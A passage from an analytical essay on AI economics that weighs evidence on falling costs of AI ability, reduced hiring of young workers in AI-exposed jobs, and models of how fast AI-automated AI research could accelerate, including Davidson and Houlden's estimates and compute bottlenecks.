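The month effect, which measures how the price changes when ability stays the same, fell by 0.51 a year in natural logarithms, or about 40 per cent (95 per cent interval 10 to 59 per cent), although the average posted price rose slightly. The whole fall came in 2025, in steps when new models went on sale, and there was no clear change in the first seven months of 2026.

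| Study | What it measures | Annual fall in price |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, earlier study | token price of a fixed score | 9- to 900-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | cost of a fixed score on a whole benchmark | 5- to 10-fold |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | lowest cost of a fixed score, including tokens used | about 13-fold |
| Zhu | token price at constant ability, across models on sale | about 1.7-fold |

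The 1.7-fold and 13-fold falls differ partly because Zhu gave every listing equal weight, while Emberson and Roodman assumed that buyers always switch to the cheapest suitable model. But even when Zhu followed only the cheapest models above a given level of ability, their token price fell by just 37 to 57 per cent a year, depending on the level. The rest of the gap may come from different periods and benchmarks, or from savings in the number of tokens per task.

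Zhu's data cannot show which, since they include only 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch AI's lowest costs. Zhu also estimated the price per completed task in an August version of the paper, but withdrew the result in November. The token counts behind it came from a single measurement that summer, so they could not show how many tokens a model had used in earlier months.

Cost parity depends more on the price of the cheapest AI that can do the job than on the average price of all models on sale. The estimates by Gundlach and colleagues and by Emberson and Roodman are therefore more relevant to the staged argument than Zhu's average. They may still exaggerate how soon a job becomes cheap to automate, because few employers change models every month and test scores can overstate what small models can do.

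### Cheap old abilities and expensive new ones

The price of a given score was falling, but Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best models on benchmarks was rising 3- to 18-fold a year. Each new generation was larger or reasoned for longer. On GPQA Diamond, measured progress was about half as fast when they held the cost of each run constant.

These two trends are compatible because they concern the prices of different levels of ability. The price of matching last year's best score falls, while reaching this year's best score costs more than reaching last year's did when it was new.

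The cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls fastest soon after the score is first reached. Emberson and Roodman found that, on average across the five benchmarks, this cost fell by 66 per cent a quarter at first and by 32 per cent a quarter two years later. Over a full year, those rates would cut the cost about 75-fold and 4.7-fold. But the pattern was clear in only three of the benchmarks.

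One possible explanation, which they did not test, is that the first company with a new ability can charge extra until others catch up. The price would then fall faster than the cost of running the model. A developer that uses its own model for research does not pay that extra charge, so it could afford to use the model well before its customers could.

The second premise of the staged argument is therefore right about new abilities, but the expensive period recurs, so some of what AI can do will be expensive as long as developers keep adding abilities. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, Epoch AI has also estimated that the cost of training the best language models has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. In 2026, AI can be very cheap or very expensive, depending on the model and the task.

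### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence on job losses comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from ADP, an American payroll company. The paper follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month. It sorts occupations into five equal groups by how much of the work a language model could in principle do, and compares employment in these groups by age.

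They found no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment in their sample rose by about 6 per cent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. Even in the most exposed group of occupations it rose by about 4 per cent. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed jobs (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Older workers had no comparable gap.

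The gap had been 15 per cent in July 2025 by the same measure. Earlier versions of the paper emphasised figures of 13 and 16 per cent, but these are not directly comparable with the 19 per cent because they were adjusted for changes at each firm.

The gap grew mainly because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data on requests to Anthropic's Claude to classify how AI was used in each occupation, separating requests that handed over a task from requests for help with one. Employment of young workers fell where AI mostly substituted for human work, but where it mostly complemented that work, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced staff. This fits Hanson's distinction well. However, base pay changed little, whereas in his model wages fall as soon as machines compete with people for the same job.

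The difference between age groups may exist because language models can supply what is in textbooks and manuals, which is most of what a new graduate knows. Experienced employees have also learned things on the job that nobody has written down. Firms can then use AI for the routine work they used to give to beginners, and their senior staff get more done.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues stressed that they had not established what caused the pattern. Some differences between the occupations began before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. The gap is smaller after controlling for education, perhaps because something other than AI is hurting young graduates, or perhaps because AI affects the work graduates do. It is also smaller in national surveys than in the ADP sample, which over-represents large firms and exposed occupations. The sample includes only firms that survived the whole period,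 so it leaves out jobs lost when firms closed.

Iscenko and Millet (2026) argued that attributing the decline to AI was a mistake. Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) reports mixed findings from other studies. Johnston and Makridis used American data up to 2024 and found that employment had risen in sectors more exposed to AI. Tucker found that firms in exposed industries hired fewer young people immediately after ChatGPT appeared, but some of these trends may have started earlier. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, mentions similar declines in hiring in the United States and Britain that began in 2022. ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022, so few firms could have changed their hiring plans in response before 2023.

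Remote work is a plausible alternative explanation. Many of the jobs most exposed to AI are also ones people can do from home. Beginners learn a lot from working alongside colleagues, so a firm whose staff work from home may prefer to hire experienced workers. This would reduce hiring of young people in the same occupations even if AI had no effect.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for whether people could do an occupation remotely and still found the gap. They also argued that remote work does not explain why the decline is greatest among the young and in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Remote work may well hurt beginners most, so the age pattern is weak evidence against that explanation. The automation pattern is much better evidence, because remote work gives no obvious reason for exposed occupations to differ in this way. Interest rates are a less convincing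 explanation than they were, since the gap kept growing long after rates had peaked.

AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some occupations, but nobody knows how much of the 19 per cent it caused. The third premise of the staged argument, that cheap AI takes many ordinary jobs, had not come true by June 2026. Surveys that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite had already found that nearly half of American workers used AI, so wide use does not by itself imply wide job loss. Where losses have begun, they began before AI could do an entire job. If AI does a fifth of the work of a team of five, the firm can decide not to replace the next person who leaves.

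### One sequence or many

The idea that AI first gains a skill, then gets cheaper, then displaces workers fits the record much better for individual tasks than for AI as a whole. In 2026, AI was answering science questions for a fraction of a cent, starting to affect the hiring of beginners in some offices, and failing at most long computer tasks. There is therefore no single date when AI as a whole went from expensive to cheap.

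An invented example shows how the stages can overlap. Suppose AI becomes able to do three jobs at different times, each new ability costs more at first than the last, and the cost of every ability then falls fivefold a year:

| Job | AI can first do it | AI's cost per task at first | A person's charge | Cost parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting letters | year 0 | $50 | $10 | year 1 |
| Settling claims | year 2 | $500 | $20 | year 4 |
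| Designing software | year 4 | $5,000 | $40 | year 7 |

AI becomes cheap enough to sort letters in year 1 and to settle claims in year 4, when it still costs 125 times as much as a person to design software. Every job goes through the stages in the same order, but jobs reach them at different times, so in year 4 each stage is happening in some job.

The jobs need not stay this far apart. One general model can serve many occupations, so a new version that checks its own work reliably could make it possible to automate many jobs at once, which would resemble the wide plateau in Hanson's landscape. The slow and uneven displacement up to 2026 is therefore weak evidence that later displacement will be slow.

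It also leaves open when AI research will be automated, because research, like any other job, has its own starting date and price. Suppose the software in the example improves AI, and a developer will pay $1,000 for a task that would cost an ordinary customer $40. The developer can start using AI for it in year 5. By then, machines are already cheap enough to sort letters and settle claims, but AI won't match the price of ordinary software designers for another two years.

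## AI that speeds up AI research, models and measurements

In the three-job example, a developer starts using AI to design software in year 5, but this has no effect on the cost of sorting letters or settling claims. That is unrealistic if the software is itself AI. Better AI software can make every job cheaper, and it also gives the developer better AI researchers, or more of them, for the next round of improvements. How soon this makes a difference depends on which part of AI development the AI improves.

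### Three feedback loops

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, distinguish three ways in which AI could help to produce better AI:

- In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, training data, fine-tuning and methods of reasoning for longer.
- In the chip-design loop, AI does the research and design work of the semiconductor industry, so the same factories can turn out better chips.
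- In the factory loop, AI and robots mine the raw materials, build more chip factories and run them.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Chance together with the loops above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about 3 months to train a new model | 50% | 50% |
| Chip design | many months to make enough new chips | 65% | 75% |
| Factories | years to build them | 80% | 90% |

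The chances are rough judgements about what would happen once AI had taken over all the work in a loop. They leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war.

The software loop is the fastest because it runs on chips the developer already has. Some improvements, such as fine-tuning, take much less than three months. A factory can start making a new chip design within weeks, but replacing the existing stock of chips takes longer. Nvidia's sales of AI chips had been doubling about every twelve months, so Davidson and colleagues estimated that making as many chips as already existed would take roughly a year. A new factory takes years to build, although AI might eventually shorten all these delays.

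Developers will probably automate software research before chip design or chip production. They can train AI on their own staff's work, and computers can run most of the tests. Chip designers often learn by apprenticeship at companies that do not build AI models, and their experiments involve physical materials. Automating chip production requires capable robots, which have been slow to improve.

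Self-improvement could be well under way before anyone has built a factory for it. Software research is the fastest loop but also the least likely to accelerate, because the easiest improvements run out. In the factory loop, by contrast, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and any improvement in their design makes growth faster still.

If the software loop is too weak, the staged order becomes much more plausible. Acceleration would then require machines that can do most of the work of designing chips, or even of mining, construction and manufacturing. Machines with all those abilities could also do many ordinary jobs, so large job losses would probably come before the takeoff.

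### When cheaper AI is self-improvement

In software, the fall in price and the start of self-improvement can be the same event, although they are separate steps in the staged argument. Suppose a developer has enough chips to run 1,000 AI workers at $200,000 a year each, and a human office worker costs $120,000. The AI then finds a way to do the same work with half the computation. The developer can now run 2,000 AI workers at $100,000 each, so it has twice as many AI researchers, and each is cheaper than a human office worker.

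Whether office workers notice depends on how the developer uses its chips. If an AI worker doing research is worth $1 million a year to the developer, the developer has no reason to rent it to an insurance company for $120,000. It will put the extra AI workers into research and sell only the capacity left over. The cost of AI labour can therefore fall below the human wage while the market price stays above it, at least until the developer has more AI researchers than it can use well.

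*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models two separate effects of better technology. It increases the amount of research that AI does with each unit of computing power, and it shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. The tasks are complements, so even if cheaper AI supplies a huge amount of labour for some of them, it cannot fully make up for a shortage of people to do the rest.

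Technological progress can raise the productivity of AI labour much faster than it reduces the share of research tasks that only people can do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this share starts at 20 per cent and shrinks by 0.2 per cent for every 1 per cent that technology improves. A hundredfold improvement could make AI labour a hundred times as productive but would still leave about 8 per cent of the tasks to people. An AI developer in that position would have extremely cheap AI, but its research would still be held up by the tasks that only its human staff could do.

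### When the software loop accelerates

For the case where AI does all the research, a short calculation gives the condition for acceleration. Let A be software efficiency, meaning how much AI work a fixed stock of chips can do. The calculation makes three assumptions:

1. The amount of AI research labour is proportional to A, since more efficient software lets the same chips run more researchers.
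2. Researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. Doubling their number multiplies the pace of progress by 2^λ, where λ is usually less than 1.
3. Improvements get harder to find. Each doubling of A divides the pace by 2^β.

Together they give

growth rate of A = c × A^λ ÷ A^β = c × A^(λ − β)

where c is a constant. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, or in other words if

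r = λ ÷ β

exceeds 1. In terms of the equation used earlier to test Yudkowsky's claim, a is 1 + λ − β. With λ at 0.6, the results are:

| β | r | Growth rate after one doubling of A | Growth rate after ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.07 times the original | 2 times the original |
| 0.6 | 1 | unchanged | unchanged |
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.90 times the original | 0.35 times the original |

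After ten doublings, the software is about a thousand times as efficient, but even on the accelerating path, progress is only twice as fast as at the start. An explosion with r slightly above 1 is therefore very gradual.

Researchers can also try to measure the returns to research, r, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes about 1.8 times as much work as the last, so an AI workforce that has doubled finishes it sooner. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes about 2.4 times as much work, and the doubled workforce takes longer to finish it.

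*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that progress can speed up in calendar time even if further improvements require more work, so evidence that ideas are getting harder to find does not rule out acceleration. The paper counts a process as recursive self-improvement only if the gains continue along a sequence of systems, each of which helps to produce the next. A developer whose AI has sped up only one generation of research does not yet meet that definition.

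### How Davidson and Houlden estimated r

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, added computing power for experiments to this calculation. They assumed that research effort is proportional to labour^α × computing power^(1 − α), and they held computing power constant. The returns then become

r = λ × α ÷ β

Their central values are 0.6 for λ, 0.5 for α and 0.25 for β, so r is again 1.2. They reached this figure in six steps, starting from the history of computer vision:

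| What they took into account | r after this step |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency in computer vision doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also makes it possible to train a more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Developers improve models after the main training too | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments would stop growing | 3 |
| Researchers could no longer look for easy gains on ever larger computers | 1.7 |
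| Returns will probably get worse by 2030 | 1.2 |

Several of the adjustments are larger than the gap between 1.2 and the threshold of 1. In the second step, for example, small machine-learning experiments suggested multiplying by 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. Davidson and Houlden chose 2. Multiplying by 1.7 would give a final r of about 1.0, and multiplying by 2.5 would give 1.5, so this choice could determine whether the loop accelerates.

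They allowed for this by considering values from 0.4 to 3.6, with equal probability for equal proportional changes, which puts about 58 per cent of the probability above 1. Their conclusion that progress will "probably" accelerate after the initial speed-up therefore mostly reflects where they set the limits. Ho and Whitfill also found, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), that estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models fall on both sides of 1. They warned that the data on both research effort and results are very imperfect.

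### The first year of full automation

The speed of a software explosion depends on more than r. Davidson and Houlden started from an AI that can replace every human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much labour, but in their formula it makes research only about 15 times as fast. The extra copies multiply the pace by 30^0.3, or 2.8, and the extra speed multiplies it by 30^0.5, or 5.5. Extra speed helps more because researchers working in parallel can duplicate each other's work.

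In an earlier survey, five AI researchers gave answers implying that software progress would be 10 times as fast when they considered the whole effect at once, and 28 times as fast when they added up separate sources of improvement. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, partly because less capable AI would already have found many of the easy improvements.

Davidson and Houlden also assumed a limit to how efficient software can become. Human learning over thirty years takes roughly 10²⁴ operations, and they supposed that training the AI would take 10²⁸, so AI would have to become 10,000 times more efficient to match a person. It could improve beyond that, since people have short lives, spend much of them on irrelevant things, and cannot copy what they know into each other's brains. Davidson and Houlden guessed that the limit was 6 to 16 years of progress away at the recent rate.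 They made r fall in equal steps until it reached zero at this limit.

The table shows what happens if every quantity takes its median value. Software has recently been doubling in quality every three months, by their measure, so an eightfold speed-up brings the first doubling down to about 11 days:

| Doublings completed | Days since full automation | r | Days for the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
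| 0 | 0 | 1.20 | 11.4 |
| 4 | 44 | 1.09 | 10.2 |
| 8 | 83 | 0.98 | 9.8 |
| 16 | 167 | 0.76 | 12.2 |
| 24 | 303 | 0.55 | 28.6 |

Progress accelerates for less than three months, and at its fastest it is only about 16 per cent faster than on the first day. Even so, there are 26 doublings in the year instead of the usual four. Most of the speed-up comes from the initial jump, when a large and very fast AI workforce takes over from people. Feedback mainly keeps the pace from dropping. If the AI workforce stayed at its original size and improvements got harder at the central rate, there would be only about 11 doublings in the same year.

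Davidson and Houlden assumed that software accounts for half of AI progress, so 26 doublings equal a little over three years of overall progress at the old rate. Using random combinations of values, they found about a 60 per cent chance that the explosion would compress more than three years of progress into one, and a 20 per cent chance of more than ten years. Three years separated GPT-2 from the first ChatGPT model. A jump of that size, starting from AI that already matches human AI researchers, would be on the border between a hard and a soft takeoff.

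Training new models might slow this down, since a three-month training run lasts longer than several doublings. The developer could use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training. Davidson and Houlden modelled this and found almost the same results.

The limit on efficiency is the weakest part of the estimate. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* bases it largely on guesses about how much better than a human brain a learning system could be. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, Davidson agreed that the true uncertainty was much greater than in the simulations, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

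A software explosion could also bring cheap AI to offices without any new factories. Suppose the world's AI chips can run 10 million AI workers at the moment of full automation, and there are a billion office jobs. Efficiency would have to rise a hundredfold for the chips to do them all, which would take about ten weeks at the pace in the table. It would actually take longer, because some of the measured gains would improve the quality of the AI workers and not their number. Even so, self-improvement would come first and cheap AI would follow within months, the reverse of the staged order.

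### Whether experiments are the bottleneck

All of this assumes that more AI researchers can make faster progress with the same computers. But AI research consists largely of experiments that use computing power, so if the number of researchers grows much faster than the supply of computers, they will spend most of their time waiting for computing time.

Economists measure how easily labour can replace computing power with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If labour and computing power are equally important, research effort is

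R = [½ × L^((σ − 1)/σ) + ½ × E^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

where L is labour and E is computing power for experiments, both measured relative to their starting values. The following table gives the effect of 900 times as much labour when the developer gets no more computers:

| σ | Research effort | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 240 times as much | clever researchers need far fewer experiments |
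| 1 | 30 times as much | the case Davidson and Houlden assumed |
| 0.5 | 2 times as much | experiments soon hold everything up |
| close to 0 | no increase | every idea needs its full share of computing power |

A small change in σ can thus decide whether there is any software explosion. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from data on AI companies, with opposite results from two models. In the main model, labour and computing power are good substitutes. The alternative model accounts for frontier experiments needing more computing power as AI models grow, and its estimate of σ is close to zero.

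The alternative model is reasonable if the important experiments have to be about as large as the biggest training runs. A company that buys ten times as many chips, and then trains models ten times as large, can run no more of these experiments than before. But software has kept improving even though the number of these experiments has hardly grown, so Davidson and Houlden concluded, more optimistically, that progress may not depend on running more of them.

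We can't tell which interpretation is right, because companies have been adding researchers and chips at the same time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their results. A cheaper version would use AI labour instead of human labour. The cheapest option would be to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. Their answers would be only opinions, but managers choose between staff and computing power every month.

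Scarce computing power could block the loop in another way. Cunningham and colleagues describe evidence that recent algorithms have brought much larger gains on big computers than on small ones. In the extreme case, they write

C = min(A, T) × T

for an AI's ability C, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computation used in training. If T stays at 100 while A rises from 50 to 100, ability doubles. If A then rises to 1,000, ability does not change at all, because the developer lacks the computers to take advantage of the better algorithms. A software loop would stall in that situation however many researchers it had.

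The evidence also has a more hopeful explanation. Developers expected larger computers each year, so they had good reason to look for algorithms that suited larger computers. If the supply of chips stopped growing, AI researchers might look for algorithms that work better on existing chips, and nobody knows how many they would find.

### What AI companies report about their own research

By 2026 AI companies were publishing figures on how much AI contributed to their own research. Nearly all of these figures are self-reported, and most measure activity instead of progress.

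Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the company's history into stages. Until 2023 people wrote the code themselves. Then they copied short pieces from chatbots into their work, and from 2025 agents wrote and edited whole files. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Claude's share of Anthropic's code rose from less than 5 per cent before the preview release of Claude Code to 80 per cent. By the second quarter of 2026, each engineer was also adding about eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024.

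Lines of code are a poor measure of research, since an AI can easily write more than the task needs. Anthropic also compared its models with human researchers at deciding what to do next in a research project. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, while the Claude models released in 2025 were level with the researchers at 50 per cent. This comparison is more relevant to self-improvement than lines of code, because choosing experiments well saves computing power. But it covers single decisions, and a research project depends on hundreds in a row.

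Staff at Anthropic also estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Technical workers in a METR survey gave lower estimates, between 1.4 and 2 times. Such estimates can be badly wrong. In a controlled experiment METR ran in early 2025, AI tools made experienced open-source programmers slower. The tools have improved a great deal since, but no comparable experiment has tested Anthropic's fourfold figure.

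Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart of the dollar value of AI agents that the company's median researcher used each day. It was close to zero in February 2026, about $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August, or $150,000 a year at 250 working days. Willison guessed that the sharp rise in late July came when staff first got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had separately reported that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months.

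A company's spending on AI agents is more convincing evidence that they are useful than a survey answer, because the company could use the same chips for experiments and has a good reason not to waste them. But spending measures an input to research, and a developer might spend ten times as much on agents and get only slightly better models.

Tests of complete research tasks have had mixed results. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the latest models generally did better on optimisation problems than people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on them, but the models often failed at complex debugging. In one study, experts rated AI's research ideas favourably compared with human ideas. Another found that AI had trouble both choosing good ideas and carrying them out. So by 2026 AI was very useful in AI research, but the evidence that it could do the whole job was much weaker.

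### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

People often mean different things by "recursive self-improvement". According to METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), some writers apply it to any feedback from AI to AI research, others only to feedback strong enough for faster-than-exponential growth, and others only to AI that improves itself without people. Anthropic's current work meets the first definition but not the third.

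Cunningham and colleagues avoided the phrase and asked when acceleration becomes self-sustaining. By this they meant that progress would keep speeding up even if the company hired nobody and bought no more chips. Their condition is

return to research × effect of ability on research × effect of efficiency on ability > 1

They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. Their calculation went as follows:

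1. Algorithms had been getting about three times as efficient each year, while research effort also roughly tripled. The return to research is therefore about 1.
2. A threefold gain in efficiency raises an AI's score on the index by about 7 points.
3. To sustain the process, those 7 points must make research effort three times as large, so that the next threefold gain arrives at least as quickly.
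4. Spread evenly, this means that each extra point must increase research effort by about 15 per cent.

They then compared this with Anthropic's experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped programmers at all. If Anthropic's researchers really had become four times as productive, each point raised their productivity by about 9 per cent. At 15 per cent a point, they would have become more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the loop was not yet sustaining itself, though it seemed to be getting stronger.

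The conclusion depends heavily on the first step. The paper lists several estimates of how fast algorithms improve, and each implies a different threshold if research effort still triples every year:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

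Epoch AI's tenfold estimate from 2026 would put the threshold below 9 per cent, so Anthropic might already have passed it. But the fourfold productivity gain is probably too high. If the true figure were twofold, the gain would be about 4 per cent a point and would fall short in every row. Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold since companies began using so many agents, which would lower the return and raise the threshold.

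An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If the gain were 3 per cent a point for the first eight points and 15 per cent for the last eight, the total would still be almost a fourfold increase and the average 9 per cent, but the loop would already have reached the threshold.

The same paper gives a second way to estimate the effect of ability on research. It multiplies the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers by a number for how much extra ability is worth compared with extra copies. Available estimates of this number range from 0.15 to 0.3. At the higher figure, a company would have to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the 15 per cent threshold, and at the lower figure it would have to spend all of it. In 2024, by contrast, about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing power went on experiments and other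 training that did not directly produce a released model. This method also suggests that the loop was still short of the threshold, although the estimates behind the range date from 2023. It does not depend on anyone's opinion of their own productivity.

Progress could also accelerate for a while and then stop. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI that helps optimise an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. Several researchers had observed that AI made real contributions but took only the low-hanging fruit. Amdahl's law limits the gains here, as it did for Engelbart's tools. If two processes each account for half the cost of training and AI can improve only one of them, it can't cut the total cost by more than half.

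Cunningham and colleagues expected such spurts because AI is better at improvements that a computer can check quickly. A computer can measure within minutes whether a program runs faster, but finding out whether a new kind of network is better may take a large training run. Many quickly checked improvements are also limited in size. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, can become at most twice as fast.

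METR's two economists did not think the evidence for any of these bottlenecks was overwhelming, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. In a METR study in August 2025, experts gave a median 20 per cent chance that growth in effective computation would triple by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8 per cent. In May 2026 Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. These forecasts are about different events, since an AI could build its successor without being any faster at it than people were.

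### Research skill without office skill

Most models of takeoff give AI a single level of ability for both research and ordinary work. Cunningham and colleagues separated the two. Only the abilities that help with AI research feed back into further progress. An AI that became far better at designing algorithms would speed up AI research just as much even if it remained unreliable at the messy office tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*.

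Developers can train an AI on algorithm design with millions of automatic tests, as they can in mathematics and games, but they have nothing similar for calming an angry customer or noticing that an expense claim looks wrong. This difference is probably the best reason to doubt that job losses must come before self-improvement. According to the paper, a self-sustaining acceleration was more likely to begin in narrow abilities such as algorithm design than in broad ones. The public might then see remarkable mathematics and better materials while employment statistics barely changed.

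Sales of AI could still influence when this happens. A company that earns more can buy more chips for training and experiments, as with the billion dollars in Yudkowsky's third trigger. Cunningham and colleagues note that this already happens at individual companies, without a large effect on the whole economy. Investors currently pay for much of the expansion because they expect future profits, so companies can get chips before AI has taken many jobs. At least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled after local opposition in the first three months of 2026. If such opposition keeps blocking data centres, or the expected profits never appear, progress may have to depend on software improvements alone.

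Narrow self-improvement might not stay narrow for long, because an AI that is good only at improving algorithms could find one that learns a new job from a few examples and keeps learning while people use it. Training an AI that uses this algorithm to work as a clerk would take little more data than training a person. Much of the work that had been too messy to automate could become cheap to automate within a few months of the discovery.
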